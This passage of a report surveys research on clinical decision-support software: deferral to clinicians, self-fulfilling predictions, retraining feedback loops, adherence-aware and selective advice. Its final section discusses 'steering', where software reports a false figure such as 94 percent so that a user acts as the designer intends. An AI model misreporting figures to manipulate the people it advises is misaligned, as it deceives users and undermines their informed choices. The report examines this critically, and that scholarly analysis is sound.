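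Their formula gives the maximum random share. Suppose a sceptic expects the treatment to lower the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the early results will be overwhelmingly favourable. The maximum is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.1), or one third. Some sceptics now follow recommendations that the software issued at random, so it can use those recommendations as an instrument to estimate the treatment's effect. As the estimate improves, the software's advice becomes more informative, and more people have reason to follow it.

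The method requires that people know how the software chooses its recommendations but do not see the earlier results. Withholding results so that patients will try a treatment would be hard to reconcile with informed consent, and doctors see how their own patients do anyway. Ngo and colleagues also assume that the treatment has the same effect on everyone, which rules out refusals by people who know it would not suit them. In the frailty example, where that assumption is false, persuading clinicians to accept A for every patient would lower the success rate from 60 to 55 percent.

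### Putting a limit on what the record hides

Software that learns from old records without randomisation can allow for the possibility that clinicians knew facts missing from the records. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) does this by assuming a limit, written Γ (gamma), on how far such facts changed the odds that a patient got a particular treatment. The software calculates the worst result its own rule could have within that limit, and sends patients to a clinician if the clinician's results are better.

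In the frailty example, clinicians gave A to half of all patients, so the average odds of receiving A were 1 to 1. The odds were 4 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so Γ is 4.

To estimate what would happen if everyone got A, software counts each recorded patient on A more than once, to represent similar patients who got B. If each had a 50 percent chance of getting A, each counts as two people. If facts missing from the records could have changed the odds fourfold in either direction, the chance was between 20 and 80 percent, so each patient might count as anywhere from 1.25 to 5 people. In the worst case, the 350 successes count as 1.25 people each and the 150 failures as 5 each. The success rate is then 437.5 / (437.5 + 750), or 37 percent.

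| Assumed limit (Γ) | Worst-case success rate if everyone gets A | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 70% | Give A to everyone |
| 1.5 | 61% | Give A to everyone |
| 2 | 54% | Leave it to clinicians |
| 4 | 37% | Leave it to clinicians |

The clinicians' own success rate of 60 percent comes from the record and needs no adjustment. With any limit above about 1.56, the software correctly leaves the patients to the clinicians.

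This caution may make the software defer to clinicians who know nothing extra. Suppose they had chosen between A and B by tossing a coin. The record would show A working in 55 percent of patients and B in 50, and the clinicians succeeding in 52.5 percent. Giving everyone A would be an improvement, but with any limit above about 1.1, the worst case for A falls below 52.5 percent, so the software does not change the clinicians' choices. The software misses real gains like this one when the limit is too high, but it repeats the naive learner's mistake when the limit is too low. No one can determine the right limit from the record alone. Gao and Yin suggest choosing it from knowledge of the field or estimating it from data, but estimating it requires further assumptions.

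A test of the method used outcomes modelled from the International Stroke Trial and three simulated doctors. Two of the doctors rarely used unrecorded information, and the third used it often. The method did best when it had the right limit for each doctor and could route patients to a particular doctor. When the limits were too high, it still improved on the baseline, but by less. Cautious learning without the option of deferring to a doctor often did much worse. The simulation gave the doctors useful hidden information by design, so it cannot show whether real stroke doctors have any.

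Gao and Yin also prove that routing to a clinician is right whenever the clinician, using unrecorded facts, does better than the best possible rule based on the record. They leave aside the cost of the clinician's time.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In all of these examples, the recorded outcome is at least a fair guide to how the patient did on the treatment given. Software that predicts a harmful event has an additional problem, because clinicians who heed its warning may prevent the event. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among patients who get it.

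| | Clinicians ignore the alerts | Clinicians treat every alerted patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% |
| Share of all deteriorations that had an alert | 67% | 50% |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks better in the hospital where nobody uses it. A prediction that changes what it predicts is called *performative*, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys examples from medicine and lending.

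Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large the distortion can get. They simulated clinicians who treated some of the patients flagged by a published model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. At the start, in 86 percent of pairs made up of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the model had given the higher risk to the patient who deteriorated. As the simulated clinicians acted on more alerts and their treatment became more effective, that figure fell to 24 percent, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. The model had rated nearly all the patients who still deteriorated as low-risk.

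Few hospitals will approach that extreme, but in a separate simulation, an increase of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated was enough to distort the model's measured performance. The share of deteriorations it seemed to catch was off by about 40 percent, and the share of its alerts that seemed correct was off by about 65 percent. A hospital that trusted those figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

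Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the events that treatment prevented. In the example with 100 alerts, 20 patients deteriorated and treatment saved another 20, so 40 percent of the alerts were correct. It is hard to know that treatment saved 20, because that requires a sound estimate of its effect. The correction worked in their simulations, but the simulated clinicians never based treatment on facts that only they could see, so the simulations did not test the correction against the kind of confounding that biases the naive learner.

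A hospital could instead withhold the model's output for a random sample of patients and track their outcomes. That gives a clear answer, but it may deny those patients a useful warning, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical and regulatory limits can rule it out. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly alike. This measures the effect of crossing the threshold, whether or not anyone acted on the alert. Ignored alerts would therefore dilute the measured effect, just as nonadherence dilutes an intention-to-treat effect.

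### Retraining on the results

The damage can become permanent if developers retrain the model on the new records, which list the 20 rescued patients as people who were never in danger. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation in which a model that predicts death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining. One model can also spoil the data for another, as when a model that predicts death lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity after a model for kidney injury had been in use. The simulation used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

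Evidence from a deployed system is less alarming. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) used 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert had prevented harm, and then simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to the observed results, about one alert in ten changed the outcome. Each retraining reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent, but the losses added up over time.

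Colacci and colleagues found that, before retraining a model, it may help to drop patients who triggered an alert but had no event, since the alert may have saved them. But this also discards false alarms. In the example with 100 alerts, it would remove 80 patients, of whom treatment saved only 20. The 20 patients left in the data all deteriorated, so a retrained model could greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients.

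A model's predictions can come true because doctors act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model gives patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Only doctors who overrode the model and offered ECMO anyway would produce the evidence needed to correct it.

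Monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal the harm, because its predictions keep coming true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients. It also finds that if a model becomes less accurate at ranking patients, this may even be a sign that it is helping them.

### Clinicians' judgement inside the data

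Records from a hospital that has never used a model can still mislead a new one, because clinicians were already treating patients in danger. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well age and haemoglobin each predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Age was a strong predictor, but haemoglobin, which falls when a patient bleeds, did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this difference to doctors treating low haemoglobin effectively, whereas nobody can treat age. The comparison cannot confirm this, since low haemoglobin has many causes and some are not urgent. But a model that learned from such data could direct staff towards the oldest patients and away from those they could save.

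As with the Epic sepsis model, software can infer a doctor's concern from the tests the doctor orders. It can also learn that untested patients are probably at low risk. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined models that gained laboratory results in an update. In one experiment, the model flagged the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the share flagged fell by 72 to 80 percent in every racial group after the update. For those covered by Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes, it fell from 6.3 to 0.7 percent. Changing how the alert list was drawn up closed the gap, but changing the model did not.

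An updated model of this kind uses the clinician's inclination, even though no one asked for it. This may make the model more accurate overall, but if a doctor wrongly thinks a patient is well and orders no tests, the model becomes less likely to warn of a problem, just when a second opinion would be most useful.

Sometimes the missing outcome cannot be recovered. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions can determine whether anyone finds out if the patient would have regained consciousness. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) has experts estimate what would have happened and uses their estimates as training data. Experts disagree and can be wrong, and if they share the treating doctors' pessimism, the model will learn it. Leaving these patients out is also risky, because a model that does well on patients with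 known outcomes may do badly on the rest.

### What to record

Most of these errors become easier to avoid if the hospital records how each decision came about.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The advice, the software version and, if the software randomised the advice, the probability of each option | Nobody can use the advice as an instrument or separate the effects of different versions |
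| Whether and when the clinician saw the advice | Non-use looks like an override |
| The clinician's inclination before seeing the advice | Agreement looks like influence, and private information stays hidden |
| The treatment the clinician gave | An outcome counts for or against the wrong treatment |
| The treatment the patient took | A drug that patients avoid looks like a drug that fails |
| The reason for any departure | Developers do not learn which facts the software lacks |

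Few hospitals collect all of this. Balcarcel and colleagues argue that measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice can explain why the model seems to be losing accuracy. They note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used checklist for reporting prediction models, does not require developers to report how predictions and the resulting treatment might affect performance. The simulation study in New York and Boston also recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, since most of the proposed remedies depend on that information.

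The clinician's inclination before seeing the advice is the most burdensome item to record, because asking for it interrupts every decision. A hospital could ask in a random tenth of cases. Colacci and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by surveying clinicians about the 100 CHARTwatch alerts. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They answered after seeing the alert, so some may have thought only in hindsight that they had expected it.

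In the frailty example, the software could learn the superoptimal rule if the clinician's inclination were recorded and randomised advice sometimes changed treatment in both directions. The rule here is to follow the clinician, which would return success to 60 percent. If frailty often appeared among the stated reasons for choosing B, the hospital would also know to start measuring it.

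## Choosing what to recommend when the advice may be declined

Software that has correctly learned which treatment works best can still give harmful advice, because clinicians and patients may follow only part of it. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose recommendations that account for this. None of their papers reports a trial in patients, so the evidence comes from theory, simulations, past records and experiments with volunteers.

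### A treatment that fails halfway

In a hypothetical example, patients score 60 out of 100 for health on their current drug. A better treatment is to stop that drug and start a stronger one two weeks later, because taking the two together is dangerous. Patients who complete both steps score 90. Those who stop the old drug but never start the new one score 20, and those who never stop the old drug stay at 60.

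Suppose the clinician carries out each step with probability p, independently of the other step. Once a patient has stopped the old drug, the expected score is 90p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 70p, which exceeds 60 only if p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. The average over all patients, including those who stay on the old drug, is 60(1 − p) + p(20 + 70p).

| Chance of following each step (p) | Average score if software recommends the two-step treatment |
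|---|---|
| 0% | 60 |
| 10% | 56.7 |
| 30% | 54.3 |
| 50% | 57.5 |
| 60% | 61.2 |
| 80% | 72.8 |
| 100% | 90 |

A hospital that persuaded clinicians to follow 30 percent of the steps instead of 10 percent would make its patients worse off, because more of them would stop the old drug without starting the new one.

If p is 50 percent, the software should recommend staying on the current drug, even though the two-step treatment is better. But if a patient has already stopped the old drug, the software should recommend the new one however small p is, because any chance of scoring 90 is better than a guaranteed 20.

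### Adherence-aware recommendations

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) extends this reasoning to treatments with many steps. In its model, the patient has a state of health at each step, and the treatment affects both their immediate well-being and their next state. The clinician follows the recommendation with a fixed probability, the *adherence level*, and otherwise does what they usually do. The acceptance rate differs from the adherence level because it also counts cases in which the clinician would have chosen the recommended treatment anyway.

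To find the best advice, the software replaces the consequences of each treatment with the consequences of recommending it. At an adherence level of 70 percent, it gives the results of the recommended treatment a weight of 70 percent and the results of usual practice a weight of 30 percent. The software can then use standard methods to plan as though clinicians always complied.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that there is no limit to how much worse than usual practice advice can be when it ignores adherence. Advice that accounts for adherence is never worse on average, because the software can always recommend what clinicians already do. If the hospital knows only a range for the adherence level, planning for the lowest plausible value gives the best worst-case result. In the two-step example, if the range were 50 to 80 percent, the software would recommend the current drug. That avoids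 a possible fall to 57.5 but gives up a possible rise to 72.8.

In a simulation with five levels of illness and three drug doses, the best plan under full adherence was a low dose for the two mildest levels and a high dose for the rest. How much assuming full adherence worsened the results depended on what clinicians did when they didn't follow the plan.

| Usual practice | Adherence at which the original plan is still the best advice | Largest loss from ignoring adherence |
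|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 82% or more | 6.5% |
| Always a medium dose | 51% or more | 1.0% |
| Always a high dose | 20% or more | Close to 0% |

A hospital therefore needs to know what clinicians do instead of following the advice, as well as how often they follow it.

Changing advice that people are likely to reject has worked outside medicine. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite Sun and colleagues' study of Alibaba's warehouses, where software recommends a box size for each order. When workers were more likely than not to overrule a recommendation, the researchers changed it. Workers then departed from the advice 19.3 percent less often, and packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

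In the model, recommendations need no adjustment for the chance of being declined when patients arrive one by one and each needs a single decision. If a one-step treatment scores 90 and usual care scores 60, recommending the treatment gives an average of 60 + 30p, where p is the probability that the advice is followed. This average is never below 60. But the result assumes that clinicians' usual choices depend only on information available to the software. In the frailty example, treatment A was the best single choice based on the record, yet recommending it for everyone lowered the success rate from 60 to 57.5 percent because the advice changed treatment mainly for frail patients.

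### Advice only where it is likely to help

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) design advice around the people whose decisions it would change. Their software can recommend a treatment, recommend against it, or make no recommendation.

In the frailty example, if clinicians judge frailty correctly 80 percent of the time, the treatment they prefer is the better one on average, so the software should make no recommendation. If their judgments are no more accurate than chance, the software should recommend A.

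The method uses past records to find clinicians' mistakes. The software recommends a treatment if, on average, similar patients who did not get it would have benefited from it, and recommends against it if those who got it would have done better without it. Unlike the superoptimal rules described earlier, this method does not require clinicians to say what they are inclined to do.

It requires the designer to know how past patients would have done on the treatment they didn't get. It also assumes that advice never pushes clinicians towards the opposite choice, and that they are at least as likely to accept advice when their own choice is wrong as when it is right. The second assumption held for the physicians who answered dermatology questions with an AI assistant.

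Another, more doubtful assumption is that when the software makes no recommendation, clinicians do at least as well as they did before they had it. Clinicians used to prompts may take the absence of one to mean that nothing is wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested selective advice on 1,083 people recruited online, who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants saw the job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Either fact alone was enough to make the right decision 76 percent of the time.

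All the engineers were good applicants, so participants did not need advice about them. Most applicants of type E were good, but only because this group included engineers. An algorithm deciding alone should therefore hire type E applicants, while one that only gives advice should recommend against hiring them, provided that participants ignore its advice about engineers. The researchers called this kind of advice "complementary". Two other versions withheld advice for types B and C, where participants could use what they knew about the job.

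| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that departed from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| The algorithm's own best decision | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best decision, withheld for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, withheld for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants followed complementary advice less often than they followed the algorithm's own best decisions, but they did better with it. A designer who chose the kind of advice participants followed most often would have chosen the least useful of the four.

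The task favoured the method because the designers knew exactly what participants could see and which applicants were good. Participants also had to understand the advice. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 answered at least one question about how their algorithm worked incorrectly. Among those 376, the differences between versions of the algorithm were mostly too uncertain to interpret.

The INSPIRE prompt, which interrupted only antibiotic orders that were likely to be mistaken, is probably the closest approach to this method that has been tested on patients. However, it was not derived from this method, and the INSPIRE trial did not compare it with advice for every patient.

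### Using experts where algorithms cannot tell patients apart

Software can also use doctors' judgement selectively. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort patients into groups within which none of the available algorithms predicts the outcome well. They then check whether experts' judgements improve the predictions in each group, and use them only where they do.

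They applied this to 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had examined for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in the 148 cases (29.6 percent) where all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists' answers correlated better with the correct ones than the algorithms' did.

That advantage is smaller than it sounds. An algorithm that gives the same answer for everyone has a correlation of zero, so any useful judgement will have a higher one. Based on the published rates, 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the other 42 but missed 17 real collapses, and so got 107 patients right, compared with the algorithms' 106. The other two radiologists got 97 and 107 right.

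The first radiologist's reading was still informative. When it indicated a collapse, 79 percent of patients had one, compared with 49 percent when it didn't. This difference could justify another test, but not sending the patient home. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so doctors who also examine the patient might add more information. On the other hand, five other radiologists determined the correct answers by majority vote, which may have favoured human readers.

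The same paper considers software that different users ignore for different kinds of patients. Suppose a program must give everyone the same risk estimate. Half of its patients are under 65 and have a risk of 10 percent, and the rest are older and have a risk of 30 percent. The best single estimate is 20 percent if doctors use the program for all patients. But 10 percent would be better for a doctor who ignores it for older patients, and 30 percent would be better for one who ignores it for younger patients. Giving each age group its own estimate serves both doctors.

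Alur and colleagues prove that, if patients are grouped suitably, one predictor can do nearly as well on the patients for whom each doctor uses it as the best model for those patients from a chosen class. The guarantee requires that simple rules based on recorded facts describe when each doctor uses the predictor, so it doesn't cover overrides based on private information. It is also weaker for doctors who rarely use the predictor. They have not tested this result on data.

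### When clinician and designer want different things

Some overrides reflect different priorities. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) asks when a designer should leave the decision to someone who knows more but has different goals.

Suppose a hospital wants doctors to prescribe an antibiotic when the chance of infection is above 50 percent, but one doctor prescribes when it is above 30 percent. The software estimates a patient's chance of infection at 40 percent, and the doctor then examines the patient.

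| Risk after the examination | What the doctor does | What the hospital would want |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 70%, depending on the findings | Withholds at 20%, prescribes at 70% | The same |
| 35% or 55%, depending on the findings | Prescribes either way | Withhold at 35%, prescribe at 55% |

In the first row, the hospital should leave the decision to the doctor. In the second row, her examination never changes her decision, so the hospital would better meet its own standard by withholding the antibiotic at 40 percent. Xu proves that, in general, leaving the decision to the doctor helps only if her information can lead her to either choice and the designer would agree with each choice after seeing that information.

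A more accurate algorithm can leave a hospital worse off. Suppose that without software the doctor puts every patient's risk at 20 percent and prescribes nothing. The software divides the patients into two equal groups, with risks of 0 and 40 percent. The doctor starts treating the second group against the hospital's wishes, so a hospital that must leave the decision to her would prefer no software. Xu shows that the most accurate algorithm can be worse than none even if the hospital can take over decisions, because taking over discards the doctor's private information. In such cases the best algorithm may be precise about one possible outcome and deliberately vague about the other.

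Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already limit discretion in this way. An algorithm scores reports of maltreatment, and those above certain thresholds go forward automatically. For the rest, a social worker sees the score and decides. Requiring that a human always be able to override the software would prohibit the automatic step.

Xu's model assumes that the designer knows the doctor's priorities and the quality of her information. It also assumes that the doctor combines evidence by Bayes' rule, which the Danish doctors did not do with their AI tool. The model measures success by the designer's priorities, but if the doctor's lower threshold reflects what her patient wants, overruling her could harm the patient.

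Another way to handle conflicting priorities is to build clinicians' priorities into the advice. In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) asked 49 UK prescribers to rank fictional antibiotics that differed in toxicity, spectrum and whether patients could take them by mouth. They used the rankings to calculate how much weight prescribers gave each feature. For each real antibiotic, their algorithm adds up the weighted features and predicted side effects, then multiplies the total by the chance that the drug will work against the patient's bacteria. The algorithm gives an intravenous option about 20 times as much weight for the sickest patients as for the least ill.

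Howard and colleagues compared its choices with the drugs that doctors in a Boston emergency department had given 336 past patients.

| | Algorithm | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Choice worked against the bacteria | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Choice worked and was a preferred narrower antibiotic | 75.6% | 11.9% |
| Choice worked and was available by mouth | 69.0% | 22.6% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The others are large, but the comparison may be unfair to the doctors. Nearly half of the patients had no recorded diagnosis of urinary infection, so some doctors may have been treating something else. The differences persisted among 112 patients who had that diagnosis and whose allergies were on record.

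The study was a simulation, so it cannot show whether doctors would accept the advice. Intensive-care specialists favoured intravenous drugs, while family doctors favoured tablets. Averaging their priorities could produce advice that neither group would follow, although the researchers suggest that each hospital or specialty could supply its own weights.

### Showing where the advice is reliable

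Software can also help clinicians judge which recommendations to decline, without changing what it recommends. Suppose an AI is correct in 95 percent of common cases, which are two thirds of the total, and in 50 percent of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. A clinician who is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds would do best to follow the AI in common cases and ignore it in unusual ones, which would make the clinician right in about 87 percent of all cases. A clinician who knew only the AI's overall accuracy might follow it every time and be right in 80 percent.

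*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had performed on similar past cases improved participants' decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, even when their decisions improved.

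The paper makes recommendations for physicians, but its abstract does not describe the participants as physicians. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which appears to cover the same experiment, participants made 40 predictions about individuals for a cash bonus, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The result is promising for medicine, but it is not evidence about clinicians treating patients.

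### The objection to steering

Clinicians may reasonably take a recommendation to mean "this is the best treatment for the patient", but it doesn't mean that if the software chose it for its effect on the clinician.

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) describe an extreme case in which a loan manager underestimates high probabilities, treating an 80 percent chance of repayment as if it were 67 percent. Software that has learned this could report 94 percent so that the manager acts as if the chance were 80 percent. In a hospital, a false figure like this could also mislead a colleague who takes numbers at face value, or a patient deciding whether to consent.

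Steering can also backfire. Xu and Dean show that if the manager knows about the manipulation and has different aims, the software can credibly communicate only a range, which is less informative than an honest number. Their analysis also assumes that the manager has no private information. If a doctor does have private information, steering could push her away from a correct decision.

One reply is that useful advice always takes account of what the listener can do with it. In an example from *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), software chooses which of three tests a doctor should order. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overestimates its importance. Her average squared error is 0.14 with no tests, 0.25 with all three and 0.09 with only the second and third. Leaving out the most informative test therefore gives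 the most accurate diagnosis. Noti and colleagues see no formal distinction between simplifying for a doctor and manipulating her, but they consider such choices harder to accept if they lead to costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

In the same example, working around a doctor's weakness can also lead to more error over time. If she learns what a test means after using it once, ordering all three tests gives a large error for the first patient and none afterwards. Ordering only the second and third keeps the error at about 0.09 for every patient. Teaching her therefore produces less total error over three or more patients, although the first patient is worse off.

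A stronger reply is that much of this advice still works if the software includes an explanation. In the two-step example, it could display the message "The new drug is better if you complete the switch. If you may not, continue the current one." That message is true, and it lets a reliable clinician achieve the score of 90 for her patient, who would miss it under a recommendation based on average adherence. The hiring experiment also supports disclosure. Participants could see which recommendation went with each personality type, and the advantage of selective advice was clearer among those who understood their algorithm.

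The inflated 94 percent works only if the manager believes it, so it would fail if the inflation were disclosed. Algorithms that are deliberately vague about one outcome are an intermediate case. Xu leaves open whether users would detect such a strategy and stop trusting the software.
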